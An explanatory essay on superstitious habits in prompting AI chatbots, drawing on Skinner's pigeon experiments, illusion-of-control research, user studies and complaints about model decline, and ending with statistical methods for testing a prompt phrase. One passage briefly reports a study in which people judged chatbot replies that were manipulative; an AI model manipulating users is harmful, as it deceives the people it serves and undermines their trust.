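Tschisgale and Wulff suggest comparing a hosted model with a copy that researchers run on their own computers. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so the test would need an open model that a commercial service also offers. The researchers would send the same requests to both copies at the same times, with identical settings. No one else would use the researchers' copy, so its performance should not depend on demand.

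If quality fell at busy hours only on the hosted service, and not on a copy of the model run elsewhere, the service would be the likely cause. If it fell by the same amount on both, the service's servers could not be the cause, and the researchers should suspect the date in the prompt or a mistake in the analysis. They could test the date separately by changing only the date in the prompt, covering all twelve months and sending the requests in random order.

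The researchers would also need to decide in advance which hours count as busy. They would then test one comparison instead of 88, making a chance result much less likely. A few hundred varied questions would be better than one, because a near-tie on any single question could not decide the outcome.

The experiment would have to be large. For a model that is right about 60 percent of the time, researchers would need about 9,500 answers in busy hours and as many in quiet ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-percentage-point drop. To show that the drop was two points bigger on the hosted service than on the private copy, they would need about twice as many answers from each copy, or roughly 76,000 in all. They would need somewhat fewer if they asked both copies the same questions. A company could learn more from fewer answers, because it can record which machine handled each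 request.

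## How does an unpredictable result produce superstitious behaviour?

Hardly anyone will collect 76,000 answers to test whether a chatbot gets worse at busy hours, so people judge from the few results they happen to see. Psychologists studied what people conclude from such results long before chatbots existed, and much of this research goes back to an experiment with pigeons.

### Food by the clock

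Skinner kept pigeons at 75 percent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock moved a food hopper within reach for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree on the counts. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feeds, and another kept pushing its head into an upper corner of the cage. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and the last made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

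Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. An animal does more of whatever it was doing just before a reward. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns a little more often afterwards, so it is more likely to be turning when the next food arrives, which strengthens the habit again. Food every 15 seconds established habits much better than food every minute, because a longer gap leaves time for more unrewarded turns, which weaken the habit.

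Once a habit was strong, it could survive even when food rarely followed it. One bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times after Skinner stopped the food. Skinner compared the pigeons to card players who perform a ritual for luck. A few coincidences are enough to start the ritual, and it continues even though it often fails.

### What the birds were doing

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the work with more careful records in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. They fed four pigeons either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds, and an observer noted which of 16 activities each bird was doing from moment to moment. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings or moved along the wall, with the activity varying from bird to bird. All four eventually came to peck the wall with the food opening as the next feed approached.

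Accidental reinforcement does not explain this pattern well. The turning and flapping rarely coincided with food. The pecking did, but in the first few sessions three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, so food most often came while they were doing that. By Skinner's account, that habit should have grown stronger. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. In one bird, this happened between the seventh and eighth sessions, although the bird had not pecked the wall before.

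Food makes pigeons peck anyway, so Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the birds had learned when to expect it and pecked in anticipation. They admitted that this did not explain every case. One of their birds kept its head in the feeder opening through 26 sessions and pecked only after the schedule changed. Other laboratories had seen different habits last for a long time.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985) tested both explanations in nine experiments, which Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) describe in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*. Nearly all the pigeons turned and circled away from the hopper after eating, then came back partway through the interval. Near the hopper they stepped about, bobbed their heads and pressed their breasts against the wall. They tended to do this even when the experimenters withheld food from any bird that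 was near the hopper in the last three seconds of the interval. The circling resembled the way pigeons search a field for grain. In a later study, chickens fed on a timer scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when looking for food.

Skinner was not persuaded by the later studies. In an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he says he is "quite sure" of his original observation, having repeated it many times in lectures. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, also doubted that the later studies were true replications, because they concentrated on birds whose habits had already settled. Staddon and Simmelhag had noticed that the activities just after a feed were often the most striking, especially early in training, so Skinner may sometimes have been watching those.

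The evidence on accidental reinforcement is mixed. In many experiments, pigeons that had learned to peck for food pecked far less once the food came on a timer whether or not they pecked, and some almost stopped. In other studies, three earned rewards were enough to keep a bird responding after the food no longer depended on its actions. Some therapists give patients attention or treats on a timer to reduce behaviour such as self-injury. Accidental reinforcement should sometimes strengthen that behaviour instead, but Ingvarsson and Fernandez found that this seldom happens and quickly fades when it does. Free rewards at regular times do produce repetitive behaviour, but in pigeons most of it seems to be ordinary food-seeking, and accidental reinforcement plays a smaller part than Skinner thought.

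Pigeons can also often tell whether they caused an event. In a 1978 experiment by Killeen, a light went out either because the bird had pecked it or on its own. The bird then pecked one of two keys to report which had happened. The birds were right 80 to 90 percent of the time, and they favoured whichever report earned more food. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated the test with six pigeons and different events in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023). The birds were most accurate when a light went out and least accurate when food was delivered. The researchers suggest that eating may disrupt a bird's memory of what happened before the food arrived.

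### People with levers and lottery tickets

Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, put 20 students in a booth with three levers and did not ask them to do anything specific. A counter added a point every 30 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average, regardless of what the students did. A red lamp and a short buzz accompanied each point. Three students developed lasting superstitious behaviour. One gave the levers a few short pulls followed by long ones, another touched many things in the booth, and the third showed a steady bias in responding. Most of the others showed no consistent habit. With only 20 students, the true share who would develop such behaviour could be from about 5 to 36 percent.

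People, unlike pigeons, can make up a rule and follow it. A student may notice one coincidence, decide that long pulls earn points and keep pulling because of that theory. Ingvarsson and Fernandez therefore doubt that we can learn much about accidental reinforcement from experiments on people, though we can learn about beliefs. In one study, participants tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, though it appeared on a fixed schedule. Those who saw it every six minutes felt more in control than those who saw it every six seconds.

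A useless precaution against a rare event nearly always seems to work. If a chatbot makes a certain mistake in 2 percent of its answers, a user who adds an ineffective phrase to 20 prompts still has a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing that mistake.

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975), the best-known work on such beliefs, defines the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds justify. Langer predicted that people would have this illusion about games of pure chance that resembled tasks of skill, for example because they could make a choice. The most famous test used one-dollar lottery tickets with pictures of football players (Clark and Wohl, 2021). Langer let 27 office workers choose a ticket and gave 26 others a ticket that one of the choosers had picked. Just before the draw, all of them could sell their tickets back. The choosers asked for $8.67 on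 average, and the others for $1.96.

This result has not held up as evidence that choosing makes people expect to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and did not find the effect. In the last one, the researchers hid a dollar at random in one of three boxes and asked people for each box's chance of containing it. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated that experiment with 3,064 people. Of those who had chosen a box, 22.0 percent gave the boxes unequal chances, compared with 22.2 percent of those who had received one at random. Langer's choosers may have held out for more money for other reasons, such as the regret they would feel if they sold a ticket they had picked and it won.

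About a fifth of the people in the study by Monson and colleagues believed that some boxes had better chances than others, although the instructions said the chances were equal. This belief was more common among those who agreed with statements about luck and horoscopes. People can therefore have an illusion about chance even when making a choice didn't cause it. Langer's other suggested causes, such as competition and familiarity, need separate tests.

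### When the action makes no difference

Experiments on how people judge causes are closer to the bookkeeper's situation. They compare a participant's judgement with the contingency, which psychologists write as Δp:

Δp = P(result given action) − P(result without action)

Suppose the bookkeeper sends 100 requests and adds "Take a deep breath" to 80 of them. The phrase has no effect, and 60 percent of the answers are good with or without it.

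| | Good answers | Poor answers | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| Without the phrase | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The contingency is 48/80 − 12/20, or zero. The bookkeeper has seen a good answer follow the phrase 48 times, which can sound impressive, but the phrase preceded the same share of good and poor answers, four out of every five.

In a typical experiment, a participant plays a doctor and sees 40 or 50 imaginary patients, one at a time. Some take a drug and some do not, and the same share recover in both groups. At the end, the participant rates the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. People are fairly good at rating a drug that works, but they often give credit to one that does nothing. Matute and colleagues identify two conditions that make this error worse.

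A useless drug seems more effective when most patients would recover anyway, and when most patients take it. Both conditions increase the number of times the drug and a recovery occur together, and people give these coincidences more weight than the other cases. If 80 of 100 patients take the drug, and 80 percent recover whether or not they take it, 64 patients will take it and recover. If both rates are 20 percent, only four will. The drug makes no difference in either case, but the illusion that it works tends to be much stronger in the first.

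The error does not require wishful thinking. Matute and colleagues ran a simple learning program that adjusts its predictions whenever they differ from the result. Like people, the program overestimated the effect of useless causes at first, and it took longest to correct the error when both the cause and the result were common. The error does not require personal involvement either. In one experiment, half the participants decided who received the drug and the other half only watched the same sequence of patients, and the illusion was about as strong in both groups. A colleague who watches the bookkeeper add the phrase every day could come to believe in it too.

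People differ in how strongly they feel the illusion of control. PsyPost's *An altered perception of illusory control* quotes the researcher Griffiths on a study that made everyone act about equally often, yet the more superstitious participants still saw more causation than the others. Earlier research found that believers in the paranormal also act more often when they are free to choose, so they encounter more coincidences.

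The order of the results can also matter. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control* found that people felt most in control of a task when their success rate rose over time, even though they did not remember succeeding more often overall. This suggests a particular risk for new users of any tool, whose results improve as they learn to make clearer requests. They may credit some of that improvement to a phrase they picked up along the way.

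### How a useless phrase gets a perfect record

Sometimes the illusion starts with a record that looks good by chance. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (Chow, Goldwater and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 503 people each tested a useless drug on 40 imaginary patients. Participants who happened to see more recoveries with the drug than without it tended to rate it higher. The correlation was weak (0.20 in one experiment and 0.29 in the other), but it shows that people were partly responding to the results they saw.

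The bookkeeper's phrases can be lucky in the same way. If 60 percent of answers are good whatever the bookkeeper adds, the chance that a useless phrase succeeds three times in a row is:

0.6³ = 0.216

One phrase in five will do this. If the bookkeeper tries ten useless phrases three times each, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is:

1 − (1 − 0.216)¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

On average, about two of the ten will never have failed. The bookkeeper would naturally keep those two and drop the rest, and would remember having tested them.

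Someone who tests phrases this way is much more likely to adopt a useless one if the chatbot already does well without it. If 30 percent of answers were good, at least one of ten useless phrases would have a perfect record 24 percent of the time. At 80 percent, this would happen 99.9 percent of the time.

### Why the belief lasts

The phrase will eventually fail, because each answer still has a 40 percent chance of being poor, but one failure seldom ends a habit. If the bookkeeper gives up a phrase only after three poor answers in a row, that takes about 24 requests on average at a 60 percent success rate. At 80 percent it takes 155, which could be months of work. Unpredictable results also make each failure easy to excuse, since the bank statement may have been unusually messy or the chatbot may have changed.

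The main obstacle is that someone who always uses the phrase never finds out what happens without it. For that person, the bottom row of the table above would be empty, and the second half of the contingency formula would have no value. In the experiments by Chow and colleagues, about 8 percent of participants made the same choice, either drug or no drug, for all 40 patients, so they had nothing to compare it with. The bookkeeper may remember a time before the phrase, but the failure that prompted the search for a remedy probably stands out most.

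Using the phrase all the time is sensible for someone who wants good answers and thinks it might help, because it takes almost no effort and leaving it out feels like a risk. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could give a useless drug that either had side effects or had none. They gave the harmless version more often and came to believe in it more strongly. Four words at the end of a request likewise have no side effects to discourage their use. Belief leads to more use, and more use produces more coincidences, which strengthen the belief.

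A false belief can also hide a real cause. In another experiment from the same group, participants first developed either a strong or a weak belief in drug A, which was useless. They all then saw patients who took A together with drug B and recovered more often than untreated patients. B caused the difference, but participants who believed strongly in A rated B as less effective than the others did. Similarly, a bookkeeper who starts giving clearer instructions but leaves the old phrase in the request may credit the phrase for the improvement.

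Some superstitions concern actions that seem to bring bad luck, and these persist because people avoid the actions rather than repeat them. A person who thinks row 13 is unlucky avoids sitting there, and so never learns that it is as good as any other row. Matute and colleagues advise such people to sit in row 13 more often.

### Superstitious learning in organisations

Groups can make the same mistake, and their habits may outlast the people who started them. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe how organisations turn conclusions from past experience into routines. They call it superstitious learning when the lesson feels convincing but the organisation has misjudged which actions led to which results. AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Organizational learning*, notes that it is often hard to tell whether something succeeded. This makes it harder to tell why.

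The bookkeeper's firm might put the lucky phrase into a template for the whole office. New staff would then use it on every request without having seen the three good answers that started the habit, and nobody could notice that requests without it do just as well.

Evidence from business suggests that experience does not always correct such errors. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* examined mergers between American banks. When managers believed their earlier acquisitions had been more successful, their next merger tended to perform worse. This link was stronger among managers with more experience and weaker at banks that systematically wrote down what they had learned. Overconfidence is a plausible explanation, but the data are observational, and managers who felt successful may also have attempted harder mergers.

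Impatience also causes superstitious behaviour. *Incremental Organizational Learning from Multilevel Information Sources* found that organisations judged the effects of a change before enough time had passed to see them. A firm that changes its template and declares success the next day makes the same mistake.

### What weakens the illusion

The most reliable remedy is to skip the action some of the time. When experimenters ask people to get as many good results as possible, people act often and overrate their influence. When experimenters instead ask them to find out how much influence they have, and advise them to act about half the time, they usually recognise that they have none. A plausible alternative explanation for the good results also helps.

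Explaining the principle has a smaller effect. Chow and colleagues had half of their participants read a page on why drug trials compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, these participants also worked through three practice cases. They still gave the drug to more than half of their patients, and they rated the useless drug as effective when 80 percent of patients recovered anyway. Across both experiments, the instruction lowered the ratings by about 7 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers attributed the improvement to participants giving the drug less often, and found no clear sign that participants interpreted the results better.

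Showing people their own mistake may work better than an explanation alone. Matute and colleagues describe a study in which researchers convinced teenagers that a piece of ordinary ferrite improved their physical and mental abilities, then revealed the trick and taught a short class on how to test such claims. In the drug task afterwards, these teenagers gave the drug less often and believed in it less than teenagers who had received neither the trick nor the class. The study cannot separate the effect of embarrassment at being fooled from that of the teaching.

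How people see the evidence also matters. In a later experiment by Chow and colleagues, participants saw all the results on one screen instead of one patient at a time. The instruction about comparing treated and untreated patients then improved their judgement directly, though the illusion persisted when most patients recovered. The bookkeeper could get the same view by listing every request, with and without the phrase, but most people have only their memory of answers that came one by one.

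## What do users of AI systems believe and do when results vary?

Few chatbot users record which requests worked, so researchers have mostly observed or interviewed them. These studies are small, and they describe users' beliefs and habits in some detail but seldom measure whether the habits help.

### How people write prompts

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which ten people who were not AI experts tried to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. The participants tried changes as they thought of them and drew general conclusions from very few results. They tended to treat a problem as solved after an instruction worked once, and might decide after one failure that the model could not do the task. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, so its failures are out of date, but people can just as easily judge a current model from a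 single try.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) observed 20 students using Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. All had used other chatbots or voice assistants. The students thought aloud as they looked up the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend trip, then answered questions about how they believed Copilot worked.

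Almost every student had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies often contradicted one another. Some students wrote as much as they could because they thought a detailed prompt produced a detailed answer. Others split the task into short prompts because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. Most had arrived at their strategy by trial and error, some had picked up ideas from friends or social media, and nobody mentioned using the company's guidance. One student had searched for prompts several times and had learned to tell ChatGPT to "assume you're an expert" before asking it to read a paper.

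Many students thought that rewording a question would change the answer, but that repeating it word for word would give the same answer unless Copilot's sources had changed. Rewording often does change the answer, but repeating a question can too, because chatbots normally pick their words partly at random. The belief that repetition gives the same answer makes useless phrases look effective. Someone who holds it would reasonably conclude from a single improved answer that the new wording worked, and would see no reason to resend the old prompt, which is the easiest way to find out whether it might have worked anyway.

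Users also have to decide whether an answer is good before they can credit a phrase in the prompt for it. One student asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, and it cited a website that uses "thyme" in a memory aid for talking to people in distress. The student noticed only after the interviewer asked what the site was about, and still thought the answer was correct because it seemed logical. A new phrase can therefore seem to work just because the answer that follows sounds plausible.

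When Copilot failed to find something, the students often blamed themselves for not writing a more specific or careful prompt. A few saw the results as more like a lottery, including one who was planning a local trip and got a coffee shop in Belgium. Seymour and colleagues did not measure which strategies gave better answers, so some of the conflicting strategies may have suited different tasks. Their participants were mostly young women, and Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time.

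Users who blame their own prompts for bad results are sometimes right, though they may blame the wrong part of the prompt. *Substance Beats Style* examined how beginning programmers revised their prompts when a model wrote faulty code. The researchers recorded which pieces of information about the code's intended behavior each prompt included. Prompts that lacked one almost always failed, and students got stuck because they kept making trivial edits instead of adding what was missing. The researchers also swapped technical terms in the prompts to test whether vocabulary was the problem. Correcting a student's non-standard term rarely helped, although some substitutions made the results worse.

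### Prompts as folklore

People also copy whole sets of instructions from one another. *Don't worry about formalities* (Gunderson, 2025) traces the "eigenprompt", custom instructions for ChatGPT that a user called eigenrobot posted on X. The October 2024 version had about 7,700 bookmarks, and two others had about 3,300 each. Other users adapted the text to their tastes and tried it on other companies' models. In February 2025, someone posted Claude's advice on how to dance to electronic music, and several readers recognised the eigenprompt from the style alone.

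The eigenprompt clearly changes how a model writes, so using it for that purpose isn't superstitious. It instructs the model to use sarcasm, internet slang and disagreement instead of the usual politeness. But it also contains guesses about how models work. One line tells the model to return "!!!!" if its policies prevent a straightforward answer, which assumes that the model can tell when they do. Another tells it to be dismissive of irritating requests, which assumes that a model can be irritated. Gunderson calls these guesses folk theories, informal explanations that people build from experience and hearsay, and describes the prompt as a kind of folklore.

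A prompt like this can spread useless lines along with useful ones. Anyone who tries the eigenprompt will see at once that the tone has changed and may assume that the rest works too. To find out, a user would have to remove the lines one at a time and compare many answers, as Anthropic did with its own system prompt in April 2026. We can't tell from this example how many people use long, untested instructions, because it is a single prompt in one online community and bookmarks measure interest more than use.

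*The Collective Superstitions of People Who Talk to Machines*, an essay by a software blogger, offers a more generous explanation. Everyone the blogger knew had a different technique for writing prompts and proof that it worked. The blogger argues that all the techniques share the benefit of making people think before they type. If so, a person who swears by a particular template may get better answers from it and still be wrong about why. This fits the finding that missing information caused most of the beginning programmers' failures. Testing the explanation would require checking whether different templates work about equally well when they contain the same information.

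Other writers compare prompting to gambling. ava likens it to a slot machine and describes the tips people swap as an attempt to make something uncontrollable feel controllable. Digital Humanities Now's *Prompt Anxiety* (2025) draws on the critic Walter Benjamin's writing about how gamblers experience time and chance, and claims that prompt engineering has the same psychological structure as gambling. This argument is theoretical, and would be more convincing with evidence that people who get less predictable answers feel more anxious or keep trying for longer.

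### Which habits help

The table sorts common habits by the evidence for them, including the experiments on wording, seeds and time of day.

| Habit | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adding missing information or a clearer instruction | Better results in code and in school-ranking tasks | Helps |
| Pasting the whole prompt in twice | Clear gains for many models that answer without reasoning first | Helps some models |
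| Starting a new session when the old one is very long | OpenAI found that Codex did worse after repeated summaries | Helps in some tools |
| Trying again | Answers vary, so another try can succeed | Helps if the user can recognise a good answer |
| Switching to another model | Models with similar scores fail on different questions | Can help on a given request |
| Offering a tip or saying "please" | Gains for some models or questions, losses for others | No dependable benefit |
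| Using 42 as a training seed | No advantage across 13 tasks | No benefit found |
| Saving difficult requests for quiet hours | No convincing effect on quality | No benefit found |
| Keeping a long file of personal instructions | Effect of most lines unknown | Mostly untested |
| Copying a phrase from social media | Results for one model often don't apply to another | Usually untested on the user's own task |

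Retrying a failed request is more useful than it may seem, but it works less often than the model's average success rate suggests. Suppose half of the bookkeeper's requests are easy, with a 90 percent success rate, and half are hard, with a 30 percent success rate, for an average of 60 percent. Seven out of eight failed requests will be hard ones, so resending a failed request unchanged will work only 37.5 percent of the time. If the bookkeeper adds a useless phrase to each failed request before resending it, the phrase will seem to have fixed more than a third of the failures.

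Switching models can mislead people in the same way. A user who switches only after a failure tests the second model on requests the first has just got wrong, so any success makes the second look better. If the bookkeeper had started with the second model and switched to the first after each failure, the first might have looked better instead.

### Has anyone shown that using AI makes people superstitious?

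No published experiment seems to have shown that people develop superstitious behaviour from using AI. The claim that they do is an inference from older psychology experiments, such as Skinner's work with pigeons and the tests with imaginary drugs.

It is reasonable to infer that users form false beliefs about which phrases improve a prompt, because most answers are good and adding a phrase takes almost no effort. Both conditions strengthened false beliefs in laboratory experiments. But the psychologists knew that the action in their experiments had no effect, whereas a phrase in a prompt sometimes changes the answer. Someone who keeps using a phrase may be superstitious or may have found one that works, and an observer can't tell which without testing it.

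Some research links AI and superstition, but it concerns beliefs that people already hold. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) studied people who asked chatbots to tell their fortunes. These users connected vague predictions to events in their own lives and favoured answers that matched what they already believed. Their confidence in those beliefs shifted by an average of 9.53 points. A user who expects a certain phrase in a prompt to work might read a chatbot's answers as selectively, but the study did not look at prompting habits.

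In a fairly simple direct experiment, participants could send requests to what looks like a chatbot and choose each time whether to add a particular phrase. A program would show them a good or poor answer at random, with the same chance of a good one whether or not they had used the phrase. Researchers could measure whether participants used the phrase more over time and how effective they thought it was. If the laboratory findings carry over to AI, the false belief that the phrase helps should be stronger in a group that gets good answers 80 percent of the time than in one that gets them 30 percent.

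### Complaints with no confirmed cause

Users also form beliefs about the companies, and they have sometimes been right that something was wrong. Republic World's *‘GPT-5 Seemed Way Dumber’* (2025) reported OpenAI's Sam Altman's admission that GPT-5 seemed "way dumber" for part of its launch in August 2025 because the program that chooses a model for each question had been offline for hours. Other complaints, including two sets from autumn 2026, have no confirmed cause.

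OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew praise when it came out in September, but within days many users complained that it had become less intelligent. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reported on September 15 that Chinese-speaking users seemed to be the worst affected, and that many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to a weaker model. It suggests a shortage of computing power or a deliberate restriction as possible reasons, but gives no evidence for either. OpenAI released an update to its ChatGPT and Codex software the same day, and some users said it helped a little. The article does not quote OpenAI as saying that there was a fault or that the update was meant to fix one.

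People who install an update after several bad answers will often see an improvement even if the update does nothing, because a run of bad luck is usually followed by more ordinary results.

Users had also devised their own tests. Some asked the model how recent its knowledge was, or had it draw a bird riding a bicycle. One website used three challenges to try to identify the model from the way it generated random numbers. The idea is sensible, since a model's "random" numbers tend to follow a distinctive pattern. But 快科技 gives no error rate for the site, and without one a warning is hard to interpret. Suppose the test is right 90 percent of the time and OpenAI sends one user in 20 to a weaker model. Of 1,000 users, the test would correctly warn 45 of the 50 who had the weaker model. It would also wrongly warn 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

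In the same season, users of Google's Gemini complained on Reddit that it was getting "dumber". The website Android Authority asked its readers whether Gemini had become worse in recent months and received more than 1,200 votes. Over 60 percent said yes, just under 20 percent said no, 14.6 percent were unsure, and 5.6 percent did not use Gemini (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*).

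This poll measures the opinions of people who chose to vote, not the quality of Gemini's answers. Because the voters were not a random sample, the result could be off by much more than the roughly 3 points of sampling error expected with 1,200 votes. If 30 percent of readers thought Gemini had got worse and were four times as likely to vote as the others, they would cast 63 percent of the votes. The question also mentioned only a decline, and the published results have no separate category for readers who thought Gemini had improved.

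The readers' comments give more detail but don't establish the cause. One reader said that answers had become about five times less comprehensive, and was sure that Google had configured Gemini to use less computing power. This reader could observe the length of the answers but was guessing at the reason. Another, who preferred Claude, wrote that Gemini had last been good and competitive in December 2025, but Gemini could have fallen behind because its rivals improved, without getting worse itself.

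Users can't always find out more from companies' status pages. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI posted an incident notice for developers, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), in which it at first said only that it was investigating a potential issue. "Degraded performance" can mean slow or failed requests as well as worse answers. OpenAI also warns on the page that its availability figures combine all customers and models, so one customer can have a real problem while the figures look normal.

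### What each explanation predicts

Complaints of decline have several possible explanations, and more than one can be true at the same time. They do make different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A real fault | The same requests succeed less often than before, starting on a particular date and perhaps only in some regions or settings |
| Harder tasks | Old requests still succeed as often, but people who have moved on to more ambitious work are less satisfied |
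| Fading novelty | Each person grows less satisfied some time after starting, so newcomers are happy while long-standing users complain |
| Better competitors | Satisfaction falls after a rival improves, though old requests still succeed as often |
| Attention to failures | Complaints increase after one is widely shared, while the share of poor answers stays the same |
| Chance | Individual users have bad runs at different times, and the runs end by themselves |

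快科技 says that complaints of this kind appear within days of almost every major release. Fading novelty could explain that pattern, but so could a real shortage of computing power, since many people try a new model in its first week. Comparing these users with people who started using GPT-6 Astra in October could help separate the two explanations. If novelty was the cause, the newer users' enthusiasm should have faded in October, whereas an overload in September would have affected only people using the model then.

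The reports that Chinese-speaking users fared worse would, if accurate, suggest a real difference in service, because there is no obvious reason for novelty to fade faster in one language. However, the article relies on forum posts and does not compare the same requests in different places. Users in mainland China have also often had to reach OpenAI's models through other companies, which could have substituted a cheaper model without OpenAI's involvement.

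Chance alone can produce many sincere complaints. Suppose ten million people each send ten requests in a day, and 10 percent of all answers are poor. More than 16,000 people will find that at least half of their answers are poor, even though nothing has changed. If a few hundred of them post about it, other users may start to judge their own results more critically.

For both Gemini and GPT-6 Astra, the available evidence can't distinguish a real fault from other explanations, because it doesn't include how often the same requests succeeded before and after the supposed decline.

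### What the habits cost

A useless habit most obviously wastes effort. Typing one extra phrase takes seconds, but the beginning programmers who made trivial edits could have spent that time finding the missing clue. Long instruction files take time to maintain, and the model has to process them with every request. A line that helps with one kind of task may also do harm in another.

Self-blame can also keep a company from hearing about a real fault, since the Copilot users who assumed that a better prompt would have worked had little reason to report a failure. People don't always blame themselves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. The participants variously blamed the company, the model and the user for the manipulation. People may more readily blame a company for a reply that seems dishonest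 than for one that is merely unhelpful.

Mistaken complaints can hide accurate ones. Suppose a company receives about 400 complaints on an ordinary day. If people complain independently, that number typically varies by √400, or 20, so a fault that caused 100 extra complaints would stand out. If a popular post then raised the daily number to 10,000, the ordinary variation would be at least 100, and the same fault could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic's engineers had this kind of difficulty in 2025 and 2026.

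### The case for trying things anyway

Experimenting with prompts is still reasonable for people who know little about how a service works. Companies change their products without telling every user, and some odd tricks, such as pasting a prompt in twice, have turned out to work. Someone who tried only methods with a convincing explanation would have missed that trick.

A habit that takes little time can also be worth keeping without proof that it works. Suppose a phrase takes two seconds to add, and a poor answer takes the bookkeeper five minutes to correct. Adding the phrase saves time on average if it raises the success rate by more than 2/300, or about 0.7 percentage points. At a success rate near 60 percent, the bookkeeper would need more than 40,000 tries with the phrase and as many without it before a 95 percent interval for a gain that small excluded zero. No individual could run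 that test, so it would be unreasonable to demand proof before using the phrase.

This argument works only if the phrase is more likely to help than to harm. The largest Llama 2 model did worse with every tip researchers offered it, so anyone who copies such a phrase from a stranger using a different model risks more than two wasted seconds. Adding a missing fact to the request is a better choice because there is a clear reason to expect it to help. The argument is also weaker for a long instruction file, which takes more work and gives the model more chances to follow a line that doesn't suit the task.

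## How do practitioners tell a real change from chance?

An office that wants to add a phrase to every request has more at stake than one bookkeeper, and its staff can share the work of testing the phrase. The test takes some care but little equipment. Companies and researchers use the same principles to compare versions of a model, and outsiders have developed cheaper ways to detect when a service has changed without notice.

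### A fair test of one habit

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm wants to know whether "Take a deep breath" improves the chatbot's answers. The firm collects tasks from its own work whose right answers are already known. It gives the chatbot each task twice, once with the phrase and once without, in separate new conversations with any memory feature switched off so that the first answer can't influence the second.

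To test whether a phrase affects a model's answers, practitioners can send each task twice, once with the phrase and once without. They toss a coin to decide which request goes first and send the other within minutes, so that a change on the servers isn't mistaken for an effect of the phrase.

The person who marks the answers shouldn't know which requests had the phrase, because someone who believes it works may forgive small mistakes in those answers. A colleague can remove the labels, shuffle the answers and delete any sentence that echoes the phrase. The firm also has to settle the marking rule and the number of tasks in advance, because checking the score after every task and stopping once the answers with the phrase score higher would make a false finding much more likely.

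An AI model can grade the answers if there are too many for a person. In Kaplan's study of how fine-tuning changes behaviour, a grading model labelled the same 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time. On the main test, the grader caused 2 to 16 percent of the variability in the comparisons Kaplan broke down, and the randomness of the tested models caused most of the rest. Adding tasks would therefore have improved precision more than using a better grader. A grader's mistakes tend to cancel out if it makes them equally often on both sides of a comparison, but not if, for example, the phrase being tested makes answers longer and the grader gives long answers higher marks.

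The results might look like this for 100 tasks:

| | Right without the phrase | Wrong without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the phrase | 51 | 16 |
| Wrong with the phrase | 9 | 24 |

The success rate was 60 percent without the phrase and 67 percent with it. Of the 100 tasks, 16 succeeded only with the phrase and nine only without it. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses just those 25 tasks, because the other 75 had the same result both times. If the phrase had no effect, each of the 25 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to nine would happen 23 percent of the time. The split would have to be at least 18 to seven to pass the usual 5 percent threshold.

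*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free program that runs McNemar's test and similar ones, and corrects the results when someone makes many comparisons. Chandrahas used it to reanalyse the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o would pass the 5 percent threshold on its own, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time. But after correction for the 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not compare the models question by question, which might have shown significant differences between some of them.

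### How many answers are enough?

The number of answers a test needs depends mainly on how small an effect it should detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the phrase, the number of answers in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance threshold. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, so it would detect a real effect of this size four times in five. For a rise from 60 to 65 percent, the formula gives about 1,470 answers in each group, or 2,940 in all. That is roughly twice as many as it would take for an observed gap of exactly five points to count as significant. The extra answers are needed because chance can make a real five-point gain look smaller. Detecting a gain half as large would take about four times as many answers.

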